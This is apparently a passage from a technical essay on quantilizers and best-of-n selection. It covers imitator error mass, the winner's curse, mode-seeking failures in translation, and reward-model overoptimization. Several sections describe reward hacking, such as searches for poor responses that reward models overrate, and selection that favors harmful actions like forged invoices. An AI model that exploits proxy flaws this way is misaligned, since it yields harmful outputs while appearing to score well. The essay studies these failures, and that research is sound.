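An imitator with a low average loss can also make large errors on a rare behavior. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) considers demonstrations that contain several behaviors, each affecting training in proportion to its share of the data. In the worst case, all the excess loss comes from one behavior. If that behavior makes up 1% of the data and the average excess loss is 0.01 nats, the excess loss on the behavior itself can be 1 nat. Where people always take the same action,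 an excess of 1 nat means that the imitator gives that action a probability of only 37% and puts the other 63% on things people don't do. The rare behavior might be one that matters for safety, such as stopping when something looks wrong.

### Measurements of misplaced probability

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million samples of that output and compared the probabilities these models assigned to 500,000 fresh samples with the true ones.

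The new models gave most of these sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sequences. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error at first, but the improvement eventually leveled off. Any imperfect model will show some average shortfall in this test, because when the samples come from h, the average of log(m/h) is −KL(h‖m), which is negative unless m matches h. It is more informative that the error grew with rarity and that common sequences did not receive the missing probability.

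To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues corrupted the test sequences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions each, which gave them 15 million sequences. The model underestimated the probability of uncorrupted sequences and was about right on those with some corruption. It overestimated the probability of heavily corrupted sequences and of strings of random tokens.

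This supports the idea that an imitator can assign too little probability to rare human actions and too much to actions humans don't take. But the experiment measured errors on individual sequences, not the total probability of all ill-formed ones. A sequence can be a million times too likely and still almost never be sampled. The experiment also didn't rank sequences by utility, and randomly corrupted sequences would probably score badly under most proxies.

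Newer models raise a different concern, because their errors often look plausible. Kalai and colleagues observe that language models now avoid many simple mistakes, such as misspellings, but still invent birthdays and dissertation titles. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence described something possible but odd, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket. The other described something impossible but used a word related to the topic, such as the car's brake giving it the ticket.

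In that comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the topic. In a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest pairs never rose above chance during training, and the larger models tended to get worse. The test used only 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs, and all the impossible sentences had an inanimate object doing something only a living thing can do. It also didn't compare the models' probabilities with how often people write such sentences, so it doesn't give an error mass.

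Researchers disagree about how much such comparisons reveal. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* reports that, all else equal, grammatical sentences receive higher probability than ungrammatical ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that probability isn't a dependable marker. This dispute matters less for a quantilizer than the total probability of unacceptable outputs, which neither kind of comparison measures.

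Image models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. In an early example, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The house numbers scored 2.389 and new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favor of the house numbers. Two other kinds of model behaved similarly. However, a Glow trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

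The model can assign house numbers a high likelihood and still almost never generate them. For continuous data, likelihood is a density, and a region can have high density but so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it, because nearly all the probability belongs to sequences with about 600 heads. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed this explanation in their follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, and detected several of the difficult unfamiliar datasets by testing whether the datasets' likelihoods were typical.

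Quantilizers and best-of-n draw samples, so the 2018 result isn't direct evidence that their selections would contain many errors. It is more of a problem for a designer who treats high likelihood as proof that an action is familiar, for example when discarding actions to which the imitator assigns low probability.

Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes the effect as strongest when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data, and finds that partly trained models often detect unfamiliar inputs better than fully trained ones. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) matched the best detection methods by calculating likelihood on a pretrained network's internal representations instead of on pixels. *Local Diagnostics of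 Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the effect as an obstacle for models of this kind.

### Why a flawed proxy favors strange actions

Selection discards errors by the imitator that score badly, but a flawed proxy can score some errors highly. For example, a fundraising volunteer may know that forged invoices would bring in the most money and still not send them, because doing so is a crime and would hurt the donors. A proxy that counts only money would rank sending the forged invoices first.

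More generally, when people almost never take an action with an exceptionally high score, they may not have thought of it, or they may lack the skill or resources. The other likely explanation is that it has a drawback the proxy doesn't measure. Among ordinary actions, higher-scoring ones can be more popular, since people also want to raise money. At the extreme, this relationship can reverse, because the highest-scoring actions include those that people rejected for reasons the proxy doesn't measure.

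A learned proxy, such as a reward model trained on ratings of particular outputs, can also be unreliable on outputs unlike those. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for responses that a reward model scores highly even though they are poor and unlike its training data. The method reliably found such responses for large, state-of-the-art reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Adding them to a reward model's training data made it more robust. Because the experiment searched for failures, it shows that such responses exist, but not how often an imitator would propose them.

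Contamination still becomes large only when scarce data, or an objective that barely penalizes the mistake, leads the imitator to give such actions a noticeable share of its probability. If designers build the imitator and the proxy from the same pretrained model, the two models' errors may coincide more often than by chance, since both may favor text that merely sounds right.

### When demonstrators pursue the same goal

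People usually try to do well at what they do. When their goal matches the proxy, they demonstrate high-utility actions, and an imitator may assign too little probability to the best of these. In that case, selecting high-utility actions makes the imitator's behavior more human.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that search can improve predictions of human moves in chess and Go. They started with models trained to predict those moves, then added a search that looks ahead and shifts probability toward moves with better expected results while staying close to the original prediction. The search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100. In professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

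Jacob and colleagues also found that, with some adjustment, the search improved the average log-likelihood of human moves. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, which concern only the most likely move. Giving more weight to high-value moves can improve the log-likelihood only if, on the whole, people choose those moves more often than the imitator predicts. In the covariance identity, the covariance between the weights and r is then positive.

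A likely reason is that strong players plan ahead. A network that predicts moves without search may not capture why the best move works, and so may assign too much probability to blunders that strong players avoid. Because these blunders rank low, selection removes them.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in games against people. Allie without search adjusted its play to its opponent's rating, but against opponents rated 2500 it performed like a player rated only 2136. With a search that spent more time on positions where people think longer, it performed at 2528. The search also improved predictions of human moves for players rated 2300 and above, but accuracy across all skill levels rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

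*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since reached 57.1% accuracy without search, using a network that is designed around the geometry of the chessboard and has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. So at least some of what earlier imitators missed was due to weaknesses in their networks, not a lack of search. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the new model still underestimates the rarest, strongest moves.

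Selection helped in these games only up to a point. With the strongest search setting that Jacob and colleagues tested, accuracy fell below that of the plain imitators, to 52.4% for the 1900-rated players and 57.1% in Go. The search may have chosen better moves than people find, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it was exploiting the imitator's errors.

Chess is also unusually likely to produce underestimates at the top of the ranking. Players want to win and the proxy measures winning, millions of games are available, and the rules prevent illegal moves. In fundraising, a proxy based on money captures less of the goal, there are fewer records, and there are many more ways to break the rules. Underestimates are more likely to dominate when people can recognize good actions and have no hidden reason to avoid them, but the imitator lacks the skill to predict them. Overestimates are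 more likely when people avoid the highest-scoring actions, the records contain few examples of what they do instead, and the pattern in what they avoid is hard to learn.

The same imitator can produce both skilled human actions and strange errors. Suppose the skilled actions have 0.8% of its probability, the errors have 0.5%, and together they occupy the top of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy ranks the skilled actions above the errors, a quantilizer has 20% contamination at q = 1% and none at q = 0.5%. If it ranks the errors above the skilled actions, contamination is 50% at q = 1% and 100% at q = 0.5%.

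## The winner's curse, and how far it applies

The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even if the estimates have no bias overall. Economists call this the winner's curse. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility, so the curse affects the proxy directly. It affects the imitator's probabilities only if their errors are correlated with the proxy, or if the selection rule also favors actions to which the imitator assigns high probability.

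### Oil leases

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their reasoning. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth about the same to each. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued.

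Bids did vary widely. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Walls, in *Winner's curse*, found that from 2010 to 2018, winning bids on contested tracts in the Gulf of Mexico averaged more than double the next bid.

Thaler describes two analyses of Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969, which disagree about whether the winners lost money. One found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease across 1,223 leases. The other used a lower discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, and found that the companies profited. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

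Experiments give cleaner evidence. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The students tended to guess low, but selecting the highest bid more than offset this.

### Why the chosen estimate is too high

The same thing happens to a single decision-maker with no rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this version its name.

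Let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions of the estimation V_i averages μ_i. The decision-maker selects option s, which has the highest estimate. Let t be the option with the highest true value. Then V_s ≥ V_t, because s has the highest estimate, and μ_s ≤ μ_t, because t has the highest true value. Subtracting gives

V_s − μ_s ≥ V_t − μ_t.

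The right side averages zero over the estimation errors, because t is the same option whatever the estimates are. The left side, the overestimate of the selected option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if any other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than t. The errors don't have to be independent or normally distributed.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that all n options have a true value of zero and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The expected overestimate is the average of the largest of n such errors:

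n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ its distribution function. The factor nΦ^(n−1) is the same weight that best-of-n gives to a sample. The integral comes to 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors are then less likely to change which option wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction showing that it shrinks more slowly than they first reported. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as originally reported.

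The best-scoring option can be overestimated and still be a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. When all the options are equally good, the error can be large while regret is zero. For an AI system, an inflated proxy score is only disappointing if the chosen action is harmless, but it is dangerous if the score is inflated because the action does harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

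### Bayesian shrinkage

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose that the true values of options like these are normally distributed with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and that the errors have standard deviation σ. The adjusted estimate is

μ₀ + k(V − μ₀), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The adjusted estimate is an option's average true value, given all the estimates. Choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate uses no other information, so it introduces no further bias.

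With ten options, a mean of zero and τ = σ = 1, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18. Half the variance in the estimates is error, so k is 0.5 and that option's true value averages 1.09. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for systems that test candidate changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result.

If every option has the same prior and the same amount of error, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimated value without changing which option wins. It can change the winner if some estimates are noisier than others. With a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of τ = 2, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to about 3.1, while an estimate of 6 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to about 5.6.

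The remedy depends on the prior. If a decision-maker sets τ to 3 in the ten-option example when it is really 1, k becomes 0.9 and the adjustment removes only a fifth of the overestimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the guarantee fails when the assumed prior differs from the true one. One response is to estimate the prior from the options themselves with a hierarchical model. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a paper the statistician coauthored a year later. Mudd et al. (2025) let the amount of shrinkage vary from one online experiment to the next, which makes the results less sensitive to the prior.

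A hierarchical model can still go wrong if the winning option is unlike the others. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts randomized historical data with an arbitrarily small average error, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. The model's large errors are confined to a small range of treatments, and optimization picks a treatment from that range. Testing the model on held-out data from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. An imitator with a tiny average loss and 0.5% of its probability on forged invoices has much the same problem.

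### Which estimate the rule selects on

Both U(a) and m(a) are estimates, but a quantilizer ranks actions only by U, so the actions in the top set will tend to have inflated U scores. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the curse as arising this way, when someone trains a model of an objective and then optimizes against it.

The proof does not imply that m(a) is also too high for those actions. By the covariance identity, that depends on whether the imitator's errors are related to the ranking.

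Choosing the action with the highest m(a) favors actions whose probability the imitator overestimates. Suppose that people take each of 1,000 actions equally often, and that the imitator's log-probabilities have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The imitator will typically overestimate the probability of the action with the highest m(a) by a factor of about 15. With a million actions, the factor is about 75. A quantilizer whose proxy is unrelated to these errors selects actions that the imitator overestimates by an average factor of about 2.7, the same as plain sampling. A smaller q doesn't raise this average as long as the top set still contains many actions.

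Some rules select on both estimates. A designer might choose the action with the highest U(a) + β log m(a), hoping that the second term will rule out strange actions. This is also the most probable action under a KL-regularized policy with the same β. In the invoice example, the imitator's error raises log m from −13.8 to −5.3, so the second term penalizes forging invoices by 8.5β less than it should.

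A cutoff has a similar weakness. If the designer discards every action with m(a) below 0.1%, an action that people almost never take survives only if the imitator has greatly overestimated its probability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the equivalent calculation for a single candidate change with a true effect of −e and a measurement error with standard deviation e. If a system accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the error in accepted cases averages 1.53e, so a harmful change appears to help by about 0.53e on average.

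Shrinkage can be applied to the imitator too, but it solves only part of the problem. Suppose m(a) is a proper Bayesian average of h(a), given the training records and a sound prior. Then, for any top set chosen using only those records and a fixed proxy, the human's probability of choosing an action in the set equals q on average. But individual actions can still be errors. For example, suppose the imitator assigns a 1% chance that half of all volunteers in a certain kind of town send misleading appeals, and a 99% chance that none do. It should then give the action a probability of 0.5%. If the proxy ranks that action first, a quantilizer at q = 1% will choose it half the time, even though in 99 out of 100 such towns no volunteer would do it.

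A sound prior would also have to account for high-scoring actions that people avoid for reasons the proxy doesn't capture. Because of such actions, a very high U(a) can be evidence that h(a) is low. Lower confidence bounds are more conservative than shrinkage because they replace the average with a deliberately low estimate.

### Searching for the most probable translation

Machine translation offers a test of direct search for high m(a). A neural translation system is an imitator trained on human translations, and for years developers usually searched for its most probable output. They used beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial ones. A wider beam keeps more of them and so searches more thoroughly.

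More thorough search often made translations worse. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that the best beam width ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the languages, and that quality fell with large beams. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) included an English-German test in which quality peaked at a width of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short.

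Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested a perfect search, one that always finds the translation the model rates most probable. Adding a word to a translation can only lower its probability, so their algorithm could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

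| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable output was an empty translation. With a larger and better system, this was still true of 25.8% of them. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable output.

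Length explains much of this. If a system gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08%, so an empty output with a probability of 0.1% is more likely. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. They could not fully fix the problem without knowing the right length. Ruling out very short outputs still left many translations too short, and they concluded that the problem lay in the model itself.

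### Is the model wrong, or the search?

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) mostly blamed the search. They argued that the most probable output, or mode, is a poor summary of a distribution that spreads its probability over a vast number of reasonable translations. They drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence from systems covering six translation directions. On held-out sentences from the training data, the samples had roughly the right lengths, while beam search usually produced translations that were too short.

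An empty translation appeared at least once for between 7% and 29% of those sentences, depending on the languages, and when it did appear, it came up only about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Overall, that is roughly one to four empty outputs per 10,000 samples. By this measure the error mass from empty translations is tiny, even though exact search might return them constantly. But if a quantilizer's proxy wrongly rewarded brevity, up to about a third of the translations it selected at q = 0.1% would be empty.

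With a good proxy, selection from the same samples helped. Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. On the held-out sentences, a single random sample averaged 25.9 and beam search 29.4. Choosing the best of 30 samples by METEOR score against the human translation raised the average to 34.8. This is best-of-n with a nearly perfect proxy, and the imitator's errors did no visible harm because they scored badly. Choosing the sample most similar to the others, without access to the human translation, reached 30.2.

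Later work has supported parts of both accounts. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) continued to look for faults in the model, using exact search to find its several top-ranked outputs rather than only the first. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that the mode can be bad even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and the training data occasionally contains one of ten bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the mode once more than about 8 in 10^30 examples are bad, because the probability of a good abstract is split among so many.

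Yoshida and colleagues also found that the problem persists in larger models. The most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, was empty for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. Fixing the length helped, as it did in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment. The most probable translations of a given length, up to 12 tokens, were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence.

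Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, doubts that noisy data is the whole explanation. In a poster on the paper, Eikema notes that models can still give empty outputs the highest probability after developers remove them from the training data. Eikema suggests that generalization is the cause: a model has to treat different contexts as similar in order to predict anything in a new one, and this spreads probability onto continuations that people would not choose there.

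The number of acceptable outputs also matters. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) used the same kind of network for translation and for grammar correction, which usually has only a few good answers. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction stopped improving after a width of 10 but didn't get worse. The grammar model gave its most probable answer an average probability of 40%, so small errors in its probabilities could rarely change which answer ranked first. This resembles Smith and Winkler's result that the curse weakens as the true values move apart.

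The two accounts are compatible. Competent translators don't produce empty translations, so the model does overestimate their probability, as Stahlberg and Byrne say. But the overestimate is small in absolute terms, and the empty translation becomes the usual output only when outputs are chosen by comparing their individual probabilities, as Eikema and Aziz say. The same error is selected for sentence after sentence, whereas in a typical winner's curse a different random error is selected each time. Retraining the model would produce new random errors but would probably not remove this one.

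It is unclear whether wide beams still harm translation when the translator is a large language model. *Salute the Classic* (2024) suggests that they may not. Its translation models, based on Llama 2, scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam of width 5 and 39.2 with low-temperature sampling. But a width of 5 also worked for older systems, so this comparison doesn't test the widths at which those systems' quality fell.

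The most direct comparison between ranking by m and ranking by a separate score comes from reasoning problems. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on three 7-billion-parameter models, using 5,975 questions. When they ranked partial solutions by the model's own probabilities, widening the search never helped. When they used a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps, the search could be much wider before it stopped helping. In their analysis, the maximum useful width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the average quality advantage of correct solutions and σ is the noise in the score. A better score therefore allows a wider search before errors outweigh the benefit, but reward models also make errors, and a wide enough search will select for them too.

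## How the damage grows with selection strength

How often a quantilizer selects an error depends on q, the imitator's error mass ε, and how highly the proxy scores the errors. A simple model of the imitator combines all three in one formula. Most published experiments on selection strength vary the proxy's accuracy instead, so they test the formula only indirectly.

### Contamination in a mixture model

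Write the imitator as a mixture of human behavior and mistakes:

m = (1 − ε)h + εe.

Here e is a probability distribution over erroneous actions, not the 0-or-1 marker in the covariance identity. In this model, the imitator behaves exactly like the human with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does something the human would almost never do. Real imitators also misjudge how often humans take ordinary actions, which the model leaves out.

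The top set S has probability q under the imitator, and errors account for εe(S) of that. The quantilizer divides every probability in S by q, so

contamination = ε·e(S)/q.

The covariance identity gives the same answer, because the covariance between being in S and being an error is εe(S) − εq.

If the errors score well, contamination grows in three stages as q shrinks. At first, S contains nearly all the errors, so e(S) is close to 1 and contamination is about ε/q, which roughly doubles when q is halved. Growth slows once the cutoff is high enough to exclude some errors as well as human actions. Finally, when almost everything in S is an error, contamination levels off near 100%, and stronger selection mostly chooses among errors.

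Shrinking q never adds anything to S, so εe(S) can't rise. A tenfold cut in q therefore raises contamination at most tenfold. If developers find that 0.2% of selected actions are errors at q = 0.1, they can expect at most 2% at q = 0.01, as long as the situations and the proxy stay the same. Because e(S) is at most 1, contamination never exceeds ε/q. Keeping q at 100ε or more therefore keeps contamination at or below 1%, however the proxy ranks the errors.

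### Three kinds of error

Suppose that ε is 0.001 and the proxy utilities of human actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1). The table gives the contamination for three distributions of the errors' utilities. The last column uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also centered at 0 but produces a score above 4 about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.003% for N(0,1).

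| q | Errors follow N(3,1) | Errors follow N(0,1) | Heavy-tailed errors centered at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 40% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.0001 | 92% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 89% |

Selecting the top 0.1% of the imitator's actions means keeping those that score above 3.24. Human actions exceed this score 0.06% of the time and errors 40% of the time. Errors are a thousandth of the imitator's output, so they contribute 0.04 percentage points of the selected 0.1%, or 40% of the selected actions.

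Measuring proxy utility would not reveal the problem, because the imitator's errors make the system score higher. At q = 0.001, the selected actions have an average proxy utility of 3.69, compared with 3.37 for a quantilizer with a flawless imitator.

Errors that follow N(0,1) are spread evenly over the ranking, so selection leaves their share unchanged. The heavy-tailed errors are also centered at 0, and at q = 0.01 they make up only one selected action in 200. But extreme scores are much more common among them than among human actions, so they eventually make up most of the selected actions as selection gets stronger. A test at moderate selection strength could easily miss this. If human actions had the heavier upper tail, strong selection would remove the errors instead.

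### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an error only if it draws one. The chance that n samples include at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^n,

which is about nε when nε is small. If every error outscores every human action, this is also the contamination. Otherwise contamination is lower, because a human action sometimes wins. With ε = 0.001 and errors following N(3,1), the results are:

| n | Chance of drawing an error | Chance that an error wins | Quantilizer at q = 1/n |
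|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33% | 40% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 83% | 92% |

Best-of-n does slightly better than the matching quantilizer here because some of its choices come from below the quantilizer's cutoff, where errors are rarer.

### How often errors occur and how much they cost

Contamination is the frequency of errors among the selected actions. The expected harm from errors is contamination multiplied by the average harm of the selected errors, and that average can change with q.

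Suppose that 1% of the N(3,1) errors are catastrophic and outscore everything else, so that they make up 1 in 100,000 of the imitator's actions. Cutting q from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises total contamination from about 41% to 94%, and the share of selected actions that are catastrophic from 1% to 10%. If nearly all the harm comes from catastrophic actions, expected harm rises about tenfold while the error rate is leveling off.

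How bad the errors are also determines how much selection is worthwhile. Suppose the proxy utility is exactly the true value for every human action, but every N(3,1) error has a true value of −10. The average true value is then about 0 without selection, 1.65 at q = 0.1, 1.75 at q = 0.01 and −1.96 at q = 0.001. Mild selection helps because it picks better human actions, but stronger selection also picks a larger share of errors, which eventually outweigh that gain.

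Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this tradeoff in programming. A language model wrote solutions until one passed a limited set of tests, and a larger set then showed whether the accepted program was correct. An accepted program earned 1 point if it was correct and lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the setting, if it was not. Finding no passing program earned nothing. With a penalty for incorrect programs, the best limit on attempts was often below 10, even with computing treated as free. For weak models and high penalties, the best limit could be zero.

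Problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and a program that passed the tests on a harder problem was more likely to be wrong. Allowing more attempts therefore added accepted programs from the problems where passing the tests was the least reliable sign of correctness. The tests themselves did not become easier for a wrong program to pass as attempts accumulated.

### Curves that rise and then fall

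Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of their gold score, the stand-in for human judgment. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 19, the gain would be gone by about n = 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

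In their main experiments, they varied proxy error by training proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data. Larger proxies with more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that such curves have a simple shape. According to their theorem, true reward under best-of-n and similar rules has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

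As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, nonnegative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 40th and 80th percentiles of the proxy's ranking, 1 between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.48 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 25, 0.70 at n = 2,500 and 0.01 at n = 50,000, so it changes direction three times. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises once and then falls along the proxy's ranking. An imitator with several groups of errors at different ranks may not meet that condition, so a developer who has found one peak can't rule out another.

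In their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues varied only the proxy. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy accurate except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. Even when this affected only the top 5%, best-of-n did worse than a softer rule, which draws n samples and picks one at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. From about n = 50, the softer rule's true reward was 10% higher. To tune the rule's strength, the developer needs some true rewards, which could come from a more expensive judge, for example.

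Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. A policy with KL divergence K from the base can gain at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

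where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), more selection can't raise this limit. A quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), so it reaches that point when 1/q is 1 + 2pM. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that is q of about 0.005.

They tested how the gain depends on the amount of data by training small proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy they found the best n up to 8,192. The peak gain closely followed √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Gains therefore grow very slowly with more data. In the model, with p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by less than 40%. This experiment also varied only the proxy error, since every response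 came from the same base model.

### Heavy tails in the proxy's error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the tails of the error X in a proxy U = V + X, where V is true utility. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance that a draw exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can gain a very large proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero. Suppose that under the base policy, the reward averages zero and exceeds t with probability t^−3. At t = 1,000, that probability is one in a billion. A policy that raises it to one in a thousand increases its average reward by at least about 1, but its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.013 nats. For the same gain in average reward, a larger t makes the divergence smaller. With a light tail, such as e^−t, the divergence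 doesn't shrink this way.

A quantilizer can't do this, because at q = 0.01 it can multiply an event's probability by at most 100, which raises a one-in-a-billion event only to one in ten million. But Kwa and colleagues also analyzed a rule that keeps only actions whose proxy utility exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error X is independent of the true utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the selected actions returns to the base policy's average, because very strong selection ends up choosing on error alone. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average true utility instead grows without limit.

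Both results resemble the mixture model in that the distribution with the heavier upper tail determines the outcome of extreme selection. But with independent error, extreme selection does no worse than the base on average, whereas in the mixture model, a quantilizer that selects an imitator's errors may choose actions far more harmful than the base's typical action.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only 0.026. This suggests that the extreme version of the problem didn't affect those models, although the search covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

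Light-tailed, independent error would not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and true utility are not independent, since responses that the proxy greatly overrates may also be worse than average. An imitator would create this kind of dependence if it overrated actions that people avoid for good reason, but neither group measured whether this happened.

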